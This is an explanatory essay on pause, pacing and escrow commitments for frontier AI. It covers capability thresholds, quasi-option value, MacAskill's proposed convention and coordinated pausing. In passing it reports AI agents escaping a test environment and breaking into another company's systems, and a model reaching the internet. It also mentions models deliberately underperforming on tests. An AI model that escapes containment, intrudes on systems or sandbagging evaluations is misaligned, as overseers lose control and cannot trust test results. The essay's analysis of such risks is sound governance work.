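# Committing in advance to a pause: agreements that buy time to decide about advanced AI

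## Two ways to commit in advance: to an outcome or to a delay

Governments and companies can make two kinds of promise about a powerful new technology before it arrives. A *commitment to an outcome* settles a question now, such as who may build the technology or own what it produces. A *commitment to a delay* leaves the question open and obliges the parties to stop, slow or hold something when a stated condition arises, so that they can decide later with more time and knowledge. Proposals for such delays have multiplied since 2023 in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most address frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time.

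A *threshold* is the stated condition that starts the delay. It can be a test result, an event or a finding by experts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will meet this threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for the change.

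A *pause* is a temporary stop to a defined activity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Pacing* means deliberately slowing how fast capabilities advance, without stopping. Developers might agree, for instance, to wait a year between model generations that now come months apart. *Escrow* means keeping a finished capability in custody, unused, until agreed conditions for release are met. OpenAI did something close to this when it deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in and closed it to its researchers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A true escrow would also include an agreed condition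 for releasing the model.

*Lock-in* happens when an arrangement becomes practically impossible for later people to change. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would abolish its own veto. A *lead* is the time a follower would need to match the front-runner's present capability. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, generation after generation, while people do less and less of the work.

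### Three agreements about space

Suppose cheap rockets and capable robots will soon let heavy industry operate on the Moon and the asteroids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies, but governments disagree about whether a company may own what it mines there. Two spacefaring powers, A and B, and all the other states could sign any of the following agreements about who may claim these resources.

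> *The Shares Agreement.* A and B each own 40 per cent of all resources beyond Earth orbit, and a fund for all other states owns the remaining 20 per cent.

> *The Silent Agreement.* The parties will exchange data on launches and collisions. (The text contains nothing about ownership.)

> *The Waiting Agreement.* Once any party can mine asteroids on an industrial scale, no party may make or recognise a claim in space until a conference of all parties has met.

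The Shares Agreement commits A and B to an outcome, leaving little open except how the owners use their portions. Signing early has an advantage because A and B do not yet know which of them will arrive first, so both may accept an even split that the eventual winner would reject. But nobody yet knows the size or uses of what they are dividing. If the split turns out to be foolish, or unjust to people the drafters overlooked, later governments can correct it only with the consent of those who profit from it.

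The Silent Agreement leaves the question open only until someone is able to act. Whoever lands working machines first then decides it in practice, and a conference held afterwards would be bargaining over mines already in operation.

Under the Waiting Agreement, a commitment to a delay, the conference can still choose shares, licences, a common fund, or no mining at all. To sign, A and B need only agree that the matter should wait. (The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a convention of this general kind for questions that advanced AI will raise.) But the Waiting Agreement does decide who holds what in the meantime. Suppose A could start mining in 2030 and B in 2032, and the conference meets in 2033. A gives up two years of sole access to the asteroids, and B gives up one year of shared access. A may use the wait to extend its lead if the text permits research, whereas a ban on research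 would let B keep its position without having to spend anything. Launch sites and orbital stations stay with their present owners throughout. If the conference never meets, the temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone having chosen that, unless the parties wrote a *default rule*, which fixes what happens if they cannot agree by the pause's end date.

So a delay favors some parties over others. Its advantage is that its effects are easier to undo than those of dividing property, though that depends on how long the delay lasts and how it ends.

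### Why the time to decide may be short

These commitments are urgent because AI advances faster than diplomacy. The most cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for a task that the model has an expected 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

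In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that AI models' time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months, so its growth can be roughly compared with the pace of lawmaking. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about 22 months from the opening of talks in 2009 to its entry into force, which was quick for a treaty of its kind. The last column below assumes half the pace that METR found, to show how much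 the comparison depends on the exact figure.

| Time that passes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 10-fold | about 3-fold |
| 22 months (New START) | about 70-fold | about 8-fold |
| 39 months (EU AI Act) | about 1,800-fold | about 43-fold |

These calculations assume that the trend will hold for three more years, and nobody knows whether it will. There are also doubts about how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the early part of the curve less impressive, but it affects the recent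 part less, because recent horizons are well above 30 minutes. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which matters most for a comparison with lawmaking, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

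A more serious objection is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR itself reports that AI agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's measure with company data on real research work. At 80 per cent success, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October 2026. If Naam is right, negotiators have more time than the middle column of the table implies, though it is unclear how much more, and even the slower column does not give them a comfortable amount.

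The other reason to expect little time is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report these figures and conclude that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

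Faster research does not have to end in runaway growth either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields better models. The recent doubling of speed counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stall this loop at once. The shortage could still stall it later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating up to superintelligence, far from inevitable.

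In designing agreements, the uncertainty matters about as much as the speed. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. If parties begin negotiating only when a threshold arrives, what they are negotiating about may change before they finish. They can agree on a short promise to wait much sooner than on a full settlement, which is the main argument for making the promise early.

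### From calls for a pause to a request for the option

The first prominent call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In the debate that followed, some researchers argued instead for a conditional pause, which would start only when a model reached a set level in tests of dangerous abilities and end when the developer could show that the danger was under control. They argued that a later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study, and that more parties would sign because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Opponents replied that by the time someone has confirmed that a model is dangerous, it may be too late to stop it.

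Developers have adopted versions of the conditional commitment in their own policies. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the highest risk tier in its policy until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that tier, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it did.

Calls for an immediate stop continued alongside these policies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. This prohibition also has conditions, but they determine when it would end, since it would begin at once.

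In 2026 frontier developers themselves began to ask for a way to slow down. On June 4 Anthropic became the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

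The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

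It had 1,134 signatories on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison cited 1,324 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text as companies.

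Stan and Nolan stress that the statement does not call for anyone to pause or slow down now. It does not reject a pause either, which let people with different views sign it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down at some point. But in the personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

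The statement is therefore a step before a commitment to a delay. It isn't binding, and it doesn't specify a threshold, an activity to stop or a length of time. Some signatories soon went further. In September, Pachocki wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

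### The order of decisions

Turning such a request into a binding promise takes a series of decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The designer first has to decide which questions to postpone, because some are easier to settle now, while nobody knows who will win. That choice determines the threshold for starting the pause. For example, a pause meant to leave time for a decision about recursive self-improvement has to start before that process is under way. The designer then decides what to halt, what only to slow and what to hold in escrow, and finally how long the pause lasts and what the parties must get done during it.

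The parties have to state those terms before anyone can work out who would gain by breaking the promise, and so what *verification* (checking by agreed means that the other parties are doing what they promised) and what penalties or rewards would keep them to it. How the pause ends comes last in this sequence, but the parties have to write it down before the pause begins, because once the pause is running, whoever benefits from the interim arrangement has a reason to prolong it.

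## Deciding which questions to postpone

A question is worth postponing when a wrong answer would be hard to undo and the parties will soon know more than they do now. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s, in arguments over dams, mines and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper on investment from the same year, showed that conventional cost-benefit analysis makes governments too quick to build. It compares the expected benefits of building with those of leaving the land alone and favors whichever is larger. This leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, since a government that leaves the land alone can still build later but can't undo building.

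Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate this with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. Congress protects them by law, and a later Congress that badly needed the energy could repeal the law. If power companies had tapped the hot water instead, the loss of underground pressure would in time have stopped the geysers, and no law could have started them again. Protection therefore has value beyond visitors' enjoyment, because it lets people find out more before they choose. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*.

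### The two-period formula

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the argument with two periods. In the first period a decision-maker either waits (*x*₁ = 0) or takes an irreversible step (*x*₁ = 1). Anyone who waited can choose again in the second period (*x*₂ = 0 or 1), but anyone who took the step is stuck with it. Between the periods the decision-maker learns an unknown fact, θ, such as the medical value of a species in the forest. The benefits are *u*₁ in the first period and *u*₂ in the second. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over everything θ might turn out to be, weighted by probability. There are three values to compare:

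- Acting now: *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)]
- Waiting and learning: *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]
- Waiting without learning: *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]

Here "max" means the better of the two second-period choices. The formulas for waiting differ only in the order of E and max. A decision-maker who learns θ can make the best choice for whatever θ turns out to be, so the averaging comes last. One who learns nothing has to make a single choice and live with it in every case. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two:

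> QOV = E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)] − max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]

The value of new information can never be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore it if it is useless. Acting now is right only if it is worth more than waiting and learning.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Keeping a forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can still clear the forest if it lacks the material, and so ends up with 320 or 140, whereas one who promises now to keep it forever ends up with 320 or 60.

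### A worked example

Suppose two powers must choose between two permanent settlements of some question about AI. The right settlement is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. The powers have no idea which is right, so if they choose now, they have a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If they wait, they will have a 90 per cent chance, and the expected value rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

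The gain from learning, 32, is the quasi-option value. Waiting also costs 5, because the benefits of a settlement arrive later, so the net gain is 27. (Investors usually mean something like this net figure when they speak of an option's value, and Traeger shows how the two measures relate.)

So far the example assumes that the pause works. Suppose instead that it fails with probability *f*, because somebody breaks out and imposes the wrong settlement. The powers are left with 20, and they have paid the cost of delay anyway. Waiting is then worth

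> (1 − *f*) × 92 + *f* × 20 − 5 = 87 − 72*f*

This exceeds 60 only when *f* is below 27/72, or 37.5 per cent. So waiting can be the better choice even when the pause has a one-in-three chance of collapsing. But this depends heavily on how much the powers learn, as the next table shows by changing only the chance of choosing correctly.

| Chance of choosing correctly after waiting | Value of waiting if the pause holds | Highest risk of failure at which waiting still pays |
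|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 87 | 37.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 79 | about 30 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 71 | about 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 63 | about 6 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 59 | waiting never pays |

Doubling the cost of delay to 10 would lower the limit in the top row only to about 31 per cent. Halving what the powers learn, so that they reach 70 per cent instead of 90, would lower it to about 20 per cent. Someone designing a pause should therefore be able to name what the parties will know by its end that they do not know now. As the OECD chapter points out, they gain nothing by delay if nothing can resolve their ignorance.

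The formula also assumes that people will gain the knowledge whether or not they go ahead. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption for wild species because people discover their medical uses through research, not by clearing their habitat. Where people can learn only by going ahead, some irreversible development may be worthwhile for the information alone. Those who wanted a later pause on AI argued similarly that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. The argument is weaker when harm takes a long time to appear. In Fisher and Krutilla's example, refrigerators leak most of their ozone-destroying gas after their owners have scrapped them, so by the time anyone detects the damage, much more is still to come.

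Waiting can do irreversible damage too. A government that puts off climate policy avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. For a pause on AI, the equivalent might be patients who die before a medicine arrives, or a rival's secret project that nobody can undo. A designer has to include such harms in the losses from delay, which could then be far more than 5.

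The result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but economists have argued over whether it holds for choices of degree, such as how many data centres to build. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) conclude in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds widely and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. There is also little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes research on Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

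### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill has proposed postponing a whole set of decisions in this way. He set out the plan in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. He thinks that AI may speed up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and that humanity may have to make many hard decisions within a few months or years.

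The plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of this period. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before any country is so far ahead that others can no longer put pressure on it, for example by withholding essential equipment or threatening to steal AI models. But it should also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and for AI to be of real help as they deliberate.

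The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel declares that the threshold has been crossed. During that month it would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). MacAskill thinks the countries that matter most are the United States, China and some European states.

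Their delegates would contribute to the discussion, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill regards this as a concession necessary for political feasibility. He compares the arrangement to the founding of the United Nations, when countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis and the United States wrote almost all of the Charter.

The convention would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation at present. MacAskill's examples are:

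- restrictions on further AI development, including indirect ones such as limits on energy use
- investment in AI safety
- how many parties may have superintelligence, and what safeguards AI systems need before release
- newly valuable resources on Earth, such as deuterium for fusion power and ocean surface for solar power
- resources in space
- new weapons of mass destruction and other disruptive technologies, such as very advanced persuasion or surveillance
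- protecting democracy once human labour, including that of soldiers and police, is obsolete
- giving people economic power once their labour is obsolete
- the rights of digital beings, and limits on the kinds of AI that people may create
- issues that nobody has thought of yet

MacAskill gives three main reasons for deciding these questions later. The people deciding will have better AI to advise them. They will also be closer to the events and have a better idea of what is likely to happen. And once the signs of an explosion are clear, many more people, including heads of government, will be willing to prepare for it. This last reason is about politics rather than knowledge, so the economists' formula does not include it. It may still be the most important in practice, because a government that sees no problem is unlikely to sign an agreement.

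He also sees advantages in a fixed occasion. AI progress is gradual, and a declared threshold would give politicians and campaigners an event to organise around and think tanks a reason to prepare proposals. The delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time, or postpone particular decisions further, for example by restricting claims in space.

### Is the plan just passing the buck?

MacAskill says the most compelling alternative is to write real rules on all these matters as soon as possible, instead of spending political effort on a "buck-passing" solution. Even minimal rules might discourage racing and theft. He replies that early rules would forgo the better advice, clearer facts and wider concern that waiting would bring. He also expects the promise of a convention to lead to more regulation beforehand, just as most of a new constitution is often drafted well before the constitutional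 convention meets.

The analogy may not hold, because people who draft a constitution ahead of time usually know that the convention will happen, while nobody knows when, or whether, MacAskill's panel would act. A commenter on the note on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined everyone waiting for an explosion that never comes while the dangers of gradual progress accumulate. The commenter also feared that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding.

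MacAskill also considers the objection that the United States might refuse to pause if it were ahead and could gain more by continuing. He replies that pausing would make theft, supply chain interruptions and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that US leaders will be uneasy about changes that could threaten their own positions. He adds that the country would lose little by pausing compared with the enormous gains still to come. Another objection is that countries that are behind would get an extra month to steal models, but he thinks most of them would gain more from taking part.

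The plan also depends on timing. It helps little if an intelligence explosion takes days or weeks, and ordinary politics could cope with one that took many years. MacAskill's best guess is something in between. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI research has so far sped up over months, which fits his guess but doesn't show that the next stage will be as slow. If the leading country were only a month or two ahead, it might decide that even this pause would give up too much of its lead. MacAskill doubts that the lead will be so short, but admits that the plan could fail for this reason.

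His least convincing reply concerns what happens after the convention. If the United States soon has overwhelming power, it can ignore the treaties. MacAskill answers that it may choose to keep them, or that the treaties could require an international project to carry out further AI development. Only the second answer gives other countries something to rely on, and they would have to obtain it while they still had leverage. (How to enforce a promise to pause is a separate problem.)

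He argues that so many subjects belong on one agenda because they will become urgent at about the same time and affect one another, and because a general convention can address issues nobody anticipated. This reasoning is reasonable for the treaties the convention produces, but it doesn't show that every item should wait for the same month.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Waiting lets the parties learn more about which policy is best, but also about who is winning, which can make a fair agreement harder to reach.

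Suppose that without an agreement, the winner of the race between the two spacefaring powers A and B will get 90 per cent of the resources and the loser 10. Both care more about securing a reasonable share than about getting everything, so we can model the value of a share as its square root, scaled so that owning everything is worth 100. Ninety per cent is then worth 95, half is worth 71 and a tenth is worth 32. If each power has an even chance of winning, the race is worth about 63 to each, so both would prefer an equal split, which guarantees them 71.

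Once A has won, it holds something worth 95 and has no selfish reason to accept an equal split worth 71. Even before then, with these numbers, A expects to do better by refusing the split if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 62 per cent. B could offer more than half, but as A's chance of winning rises, the terms move closer to what A could take by force.

Some deals benefit everyone only because the parties share the same uncertainty, and they become impossible once it is gone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses this point to challenge the common view that lasting agreements should wait until people have had time to reflect. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion may be the last time people are ignorant of certain important and lasting outcomes.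 Deals made then would tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power.

The essay warns that people could sign away a great deal before they are wise enough to judge the terms, and that they could not recover their losses by working in a world where human labour earns nothing. It therefore recommends requiring the parties to show they understand what they are signing, capping the fraction of future resources anyone can stake, and providing a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

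Parties who postpone a question under uncertainty can misjudge their own prospects and leave other people unprotected. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, southern delegates agreed that Congress could regulate commerce between the states by a simple majority. In return, Congress could not interfere with the slave trade for twenty years. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, report the view that these delegates expected settlers to move south-west, which would have given the South control of Congress by the time the twenty years were over. The settlers went north-west instead. The enslaved people, whose lives were at stake, had no part in the bargain. Not knowing who will win makes the parties fairer to each other, but it does little for people who are excluded from the negotiations, as digital beings and future generations will be.

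### When the later decision never comes

Constitutions are the best record of what happens to questions that negotiators postpone. Drafters often write that a matter will be regulated "by law", which leaves the answer to a future legislature. In a sample of 981 national constitutions, Ginsburg and Dixon found that 59 per cent contained at least one such clause on the topics they checked.

They explain the practice by two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and *error costs* are the losses from wrong decisions. Postponement can reduce both. In Kenya, for example, the two sides of the abortion debate could agree that there should be a rule, but not on what it should be. A legislature can also correct an ordinary law more easily than a constitution.

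Constitutions with more of these clauses also tended to last longer, with each extra clause associated with roughly 5 per cent lower odds of replacement. This is only a correlation, even after controls for wealth, democracy and ethnic divisions, because countries whose factions trust each other may be both more willing to leave questions open and less likely to replace their constitutions.

Iraq's constitution shows how postponement can go wrong. The drafters had to meet a deadline in a law the United States had written, although the main factions had not agreed and the Sunni parties had boycotted the preceding election. They left the new parliament to design the electoral process and much of the scheme for sharing oil revenue. Parliament did not pass a basic election law until 2009, and it had passed no national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote in 2011. Meanwhile, the Kurdish region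 had claimed the authority to pass its own oil law. A committee that was supposed to propose constitutional amendments within four months took nearly a year to form.

After the 2010 election, Iraq's parties needed nine months to form a government. Ginsburg and Dixon suggest that the postponed questions were partly to blame, because whoever governed would have so much left to decide. MacAskill's convention could have a similar effect. If the United States makes the final decisions about space, weapons and the rights of digital beings in a single month, it becomes very valuable to hold the American presidency during that month, or to have any influence over the panel that chooses when the month begins.

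Brazil had less violent divisions but still left many constitutional questions unresolved. By one count, its 1988 constitution required 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts. Its fragmented Congress never dealt with many of these questions, and the president, the courts and the state governments settled some of them instead. Judges also postpone difficult questions. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) found that judges do this in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany and India, but they also discuss the risk that delay merely puts off an inevitable conflict.

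Australia's drafters dealt with this problem by writing rules that applied until parliament replaced them. Parliament did not pass its own law on who could vote in federal elections until 1902, but the first federal election could go ahead in 1901 because the interim rules applied existing state laws. Ginsburg and Dixon recommend considering such rules whenever drafters postpone something truly important.

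### Sorting the questions

A designer can sort the questions on an agenda by asking what the parties would gain and lose by waiting. If the parties are unlikely to learn anything that would change their answer, they should *settle now*. If they may well learn something that would change it, and nobody can take the decision away from them in the meantime, they should *postpone*. If they need to learn more but would lose the chance to decide by waiting, because someone will act first or a party will lose its leverage, they should *settle provisionally* by adopting an interim rule that protects the later choice.

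The test often works better on parts of a subject than on the whole. Consider three items from MacAskill's list.

**Protecting democracy once soldiers and police are obsolete.** Legislators can settle the central principle now: no leader should be able to use automated forces to seize power or cancel an election. It is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would change this. Waiting would be dangerous because today's leaders depend on people who can refuse an order, and those people lose their influence as machines replace them. Legislators also do not know yet which party or faction will hold office when the machines arrive, so each has a reason to want limits on the others. The technical questions of how to build the principle into military systems and who should inspect them can wait until we know more.

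**The rights of digital beings.** Permanent political rights, such as the vote, are a good candidate for postponement. Research may show much more about whether any AI system has experiences, and what kind. A later legislature can still grant the vote, but withdrawing it from a large population of digital voters could be practically impossible. However, waiting may do serious harm. If some systems can suffer, nobody can undo the suffering that takes place before the law changes. The more such systems there are, the stronger the case for interim protections.

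**Resources in space.** The parties should settle this question provisionally. Under the Shares Agreement they would divide the resources too early, and under the Silent Agreement they would leave the decision to whoever arrived first. A temporary ban on claims, like the one in the Waiting Agreement, avoids both problems. Because A and B don't yet know who will lead, they could also agree now to divide a small, capped part of the resources equally and leave the rest to the conference.

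The ban could begin later, when a specified condition is met. *How to make the future better* suggests conditions such as the start of an intelligence explosion or economic activity in space reaching 1 per cent of activity on Earth. Governments would find such a rule easier to accept because it would require nothing of them today. But it would protect the later choice only if the condition is met before anyone makes the first large claims.

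## Setting the threshold that starts the pause

A ban that begins at "the start of an intelligence explosion" works only if somebody notices the start and convinces everyone else. By then, the leading company will have the most to lose by stopping and may dispute the evidence, so the parties need to agree beforehand on what will count as the start.

### What a threshold can measure

| Threshold | What it measures | When it would start a pause | How someone could game it | Likely dispute |
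|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What a model can do under test conditions | Before release, or during training if developers test that early | Train the model to pass, or test a weaker version | The developer denies that the test resembles real conditions |
| Automation of AI research | How much AI speeds up the making of better AI | Early if it relies on AI's skills, late if it relies on past progress | Withhold internal data or choose a flattering baseline | The developer credits its staff or its new chips |
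| Computing power | Calculations used to train a model | Before training begins | Split up the training, or copy a stronger model's outputs | Developers of large but harmless models object |
| Incident | Harm or loss of control that has happened | After the damage | Conceal it | The developer blames poor security, not the model |
| Expert panel | The evidence as a whole | Whenever the panel can meet and agree | Appoint friendly experts or keep information from them | Whoever dislikes the verdict attacks the panel |

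OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on capability tests and sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Automated tests give a first indication, and human experts can then investigate. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. Tests therefore tend to reveal a danger late. A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

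For self-improvement, the same policy counts a model as Critical if it is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, or if a full generation of improvement takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasts several months. The second condition is easier to verify, but it is met late, because three months of checking at that pace would allow 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's threshold, at twice the earlier pace, would be reached sooner. But someone would have to work out how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and the company keeps most of the evidence for that private.

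Computing power is much easier to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses such thresholds, but the company's own policy does not depend on them. Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, so a limit based on size would have treated the two alike. But OpenAI had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. Computing power is probably more useful for deciding which models need testing than for deciding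 when to stop.

Incidents are harder to dismiss than test scores. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their models, and members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But whether an incident happens depends on the precautions around a model as well as its abilities. Meta's model reached the internet, and then an outside system, because a testing company set up the test incorrectly. If incidents alone started a pause, a modest model at a careless company could trigger one when a far more dangerous model at a careful company would not.

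An expert panel like MacAskill's can weigh all this evidence and recognize a danger that nobody wrote a test for, but it shifts the political dispute to who sits on the panel. The parties could limit that problem by agreeing that the panel must meet and give a public answer when certain measurements occur, while leaving the answer to the panel.

### When one developer's failed test pauses the others

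In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a dangerous result at one company could stop similar work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and models like it. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
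3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold. This may be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause, for instance by requiring the model to pass harder and more varied tests.

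The scheme could rest on anything from goodwill to law.

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from the public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
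| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett considered the voluntary version the easiest of the four to start, but also the worst. A contract is firmer, but a developer could still pay the penalty and carry on, and an agreement between competitors may raise antitrust problems. They thought the shared auditor came closest to being both desirable and achievable, and they wanted governments to eventually make the scheme compulsory.

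Two hard questions remain open: how dangerous a model has to be to fail, and which other models count as "similar". A narrow definition of similarity lets a rival change its design slightly and continue, while under a broad one, a single bad result stops work unrelated to the danger.

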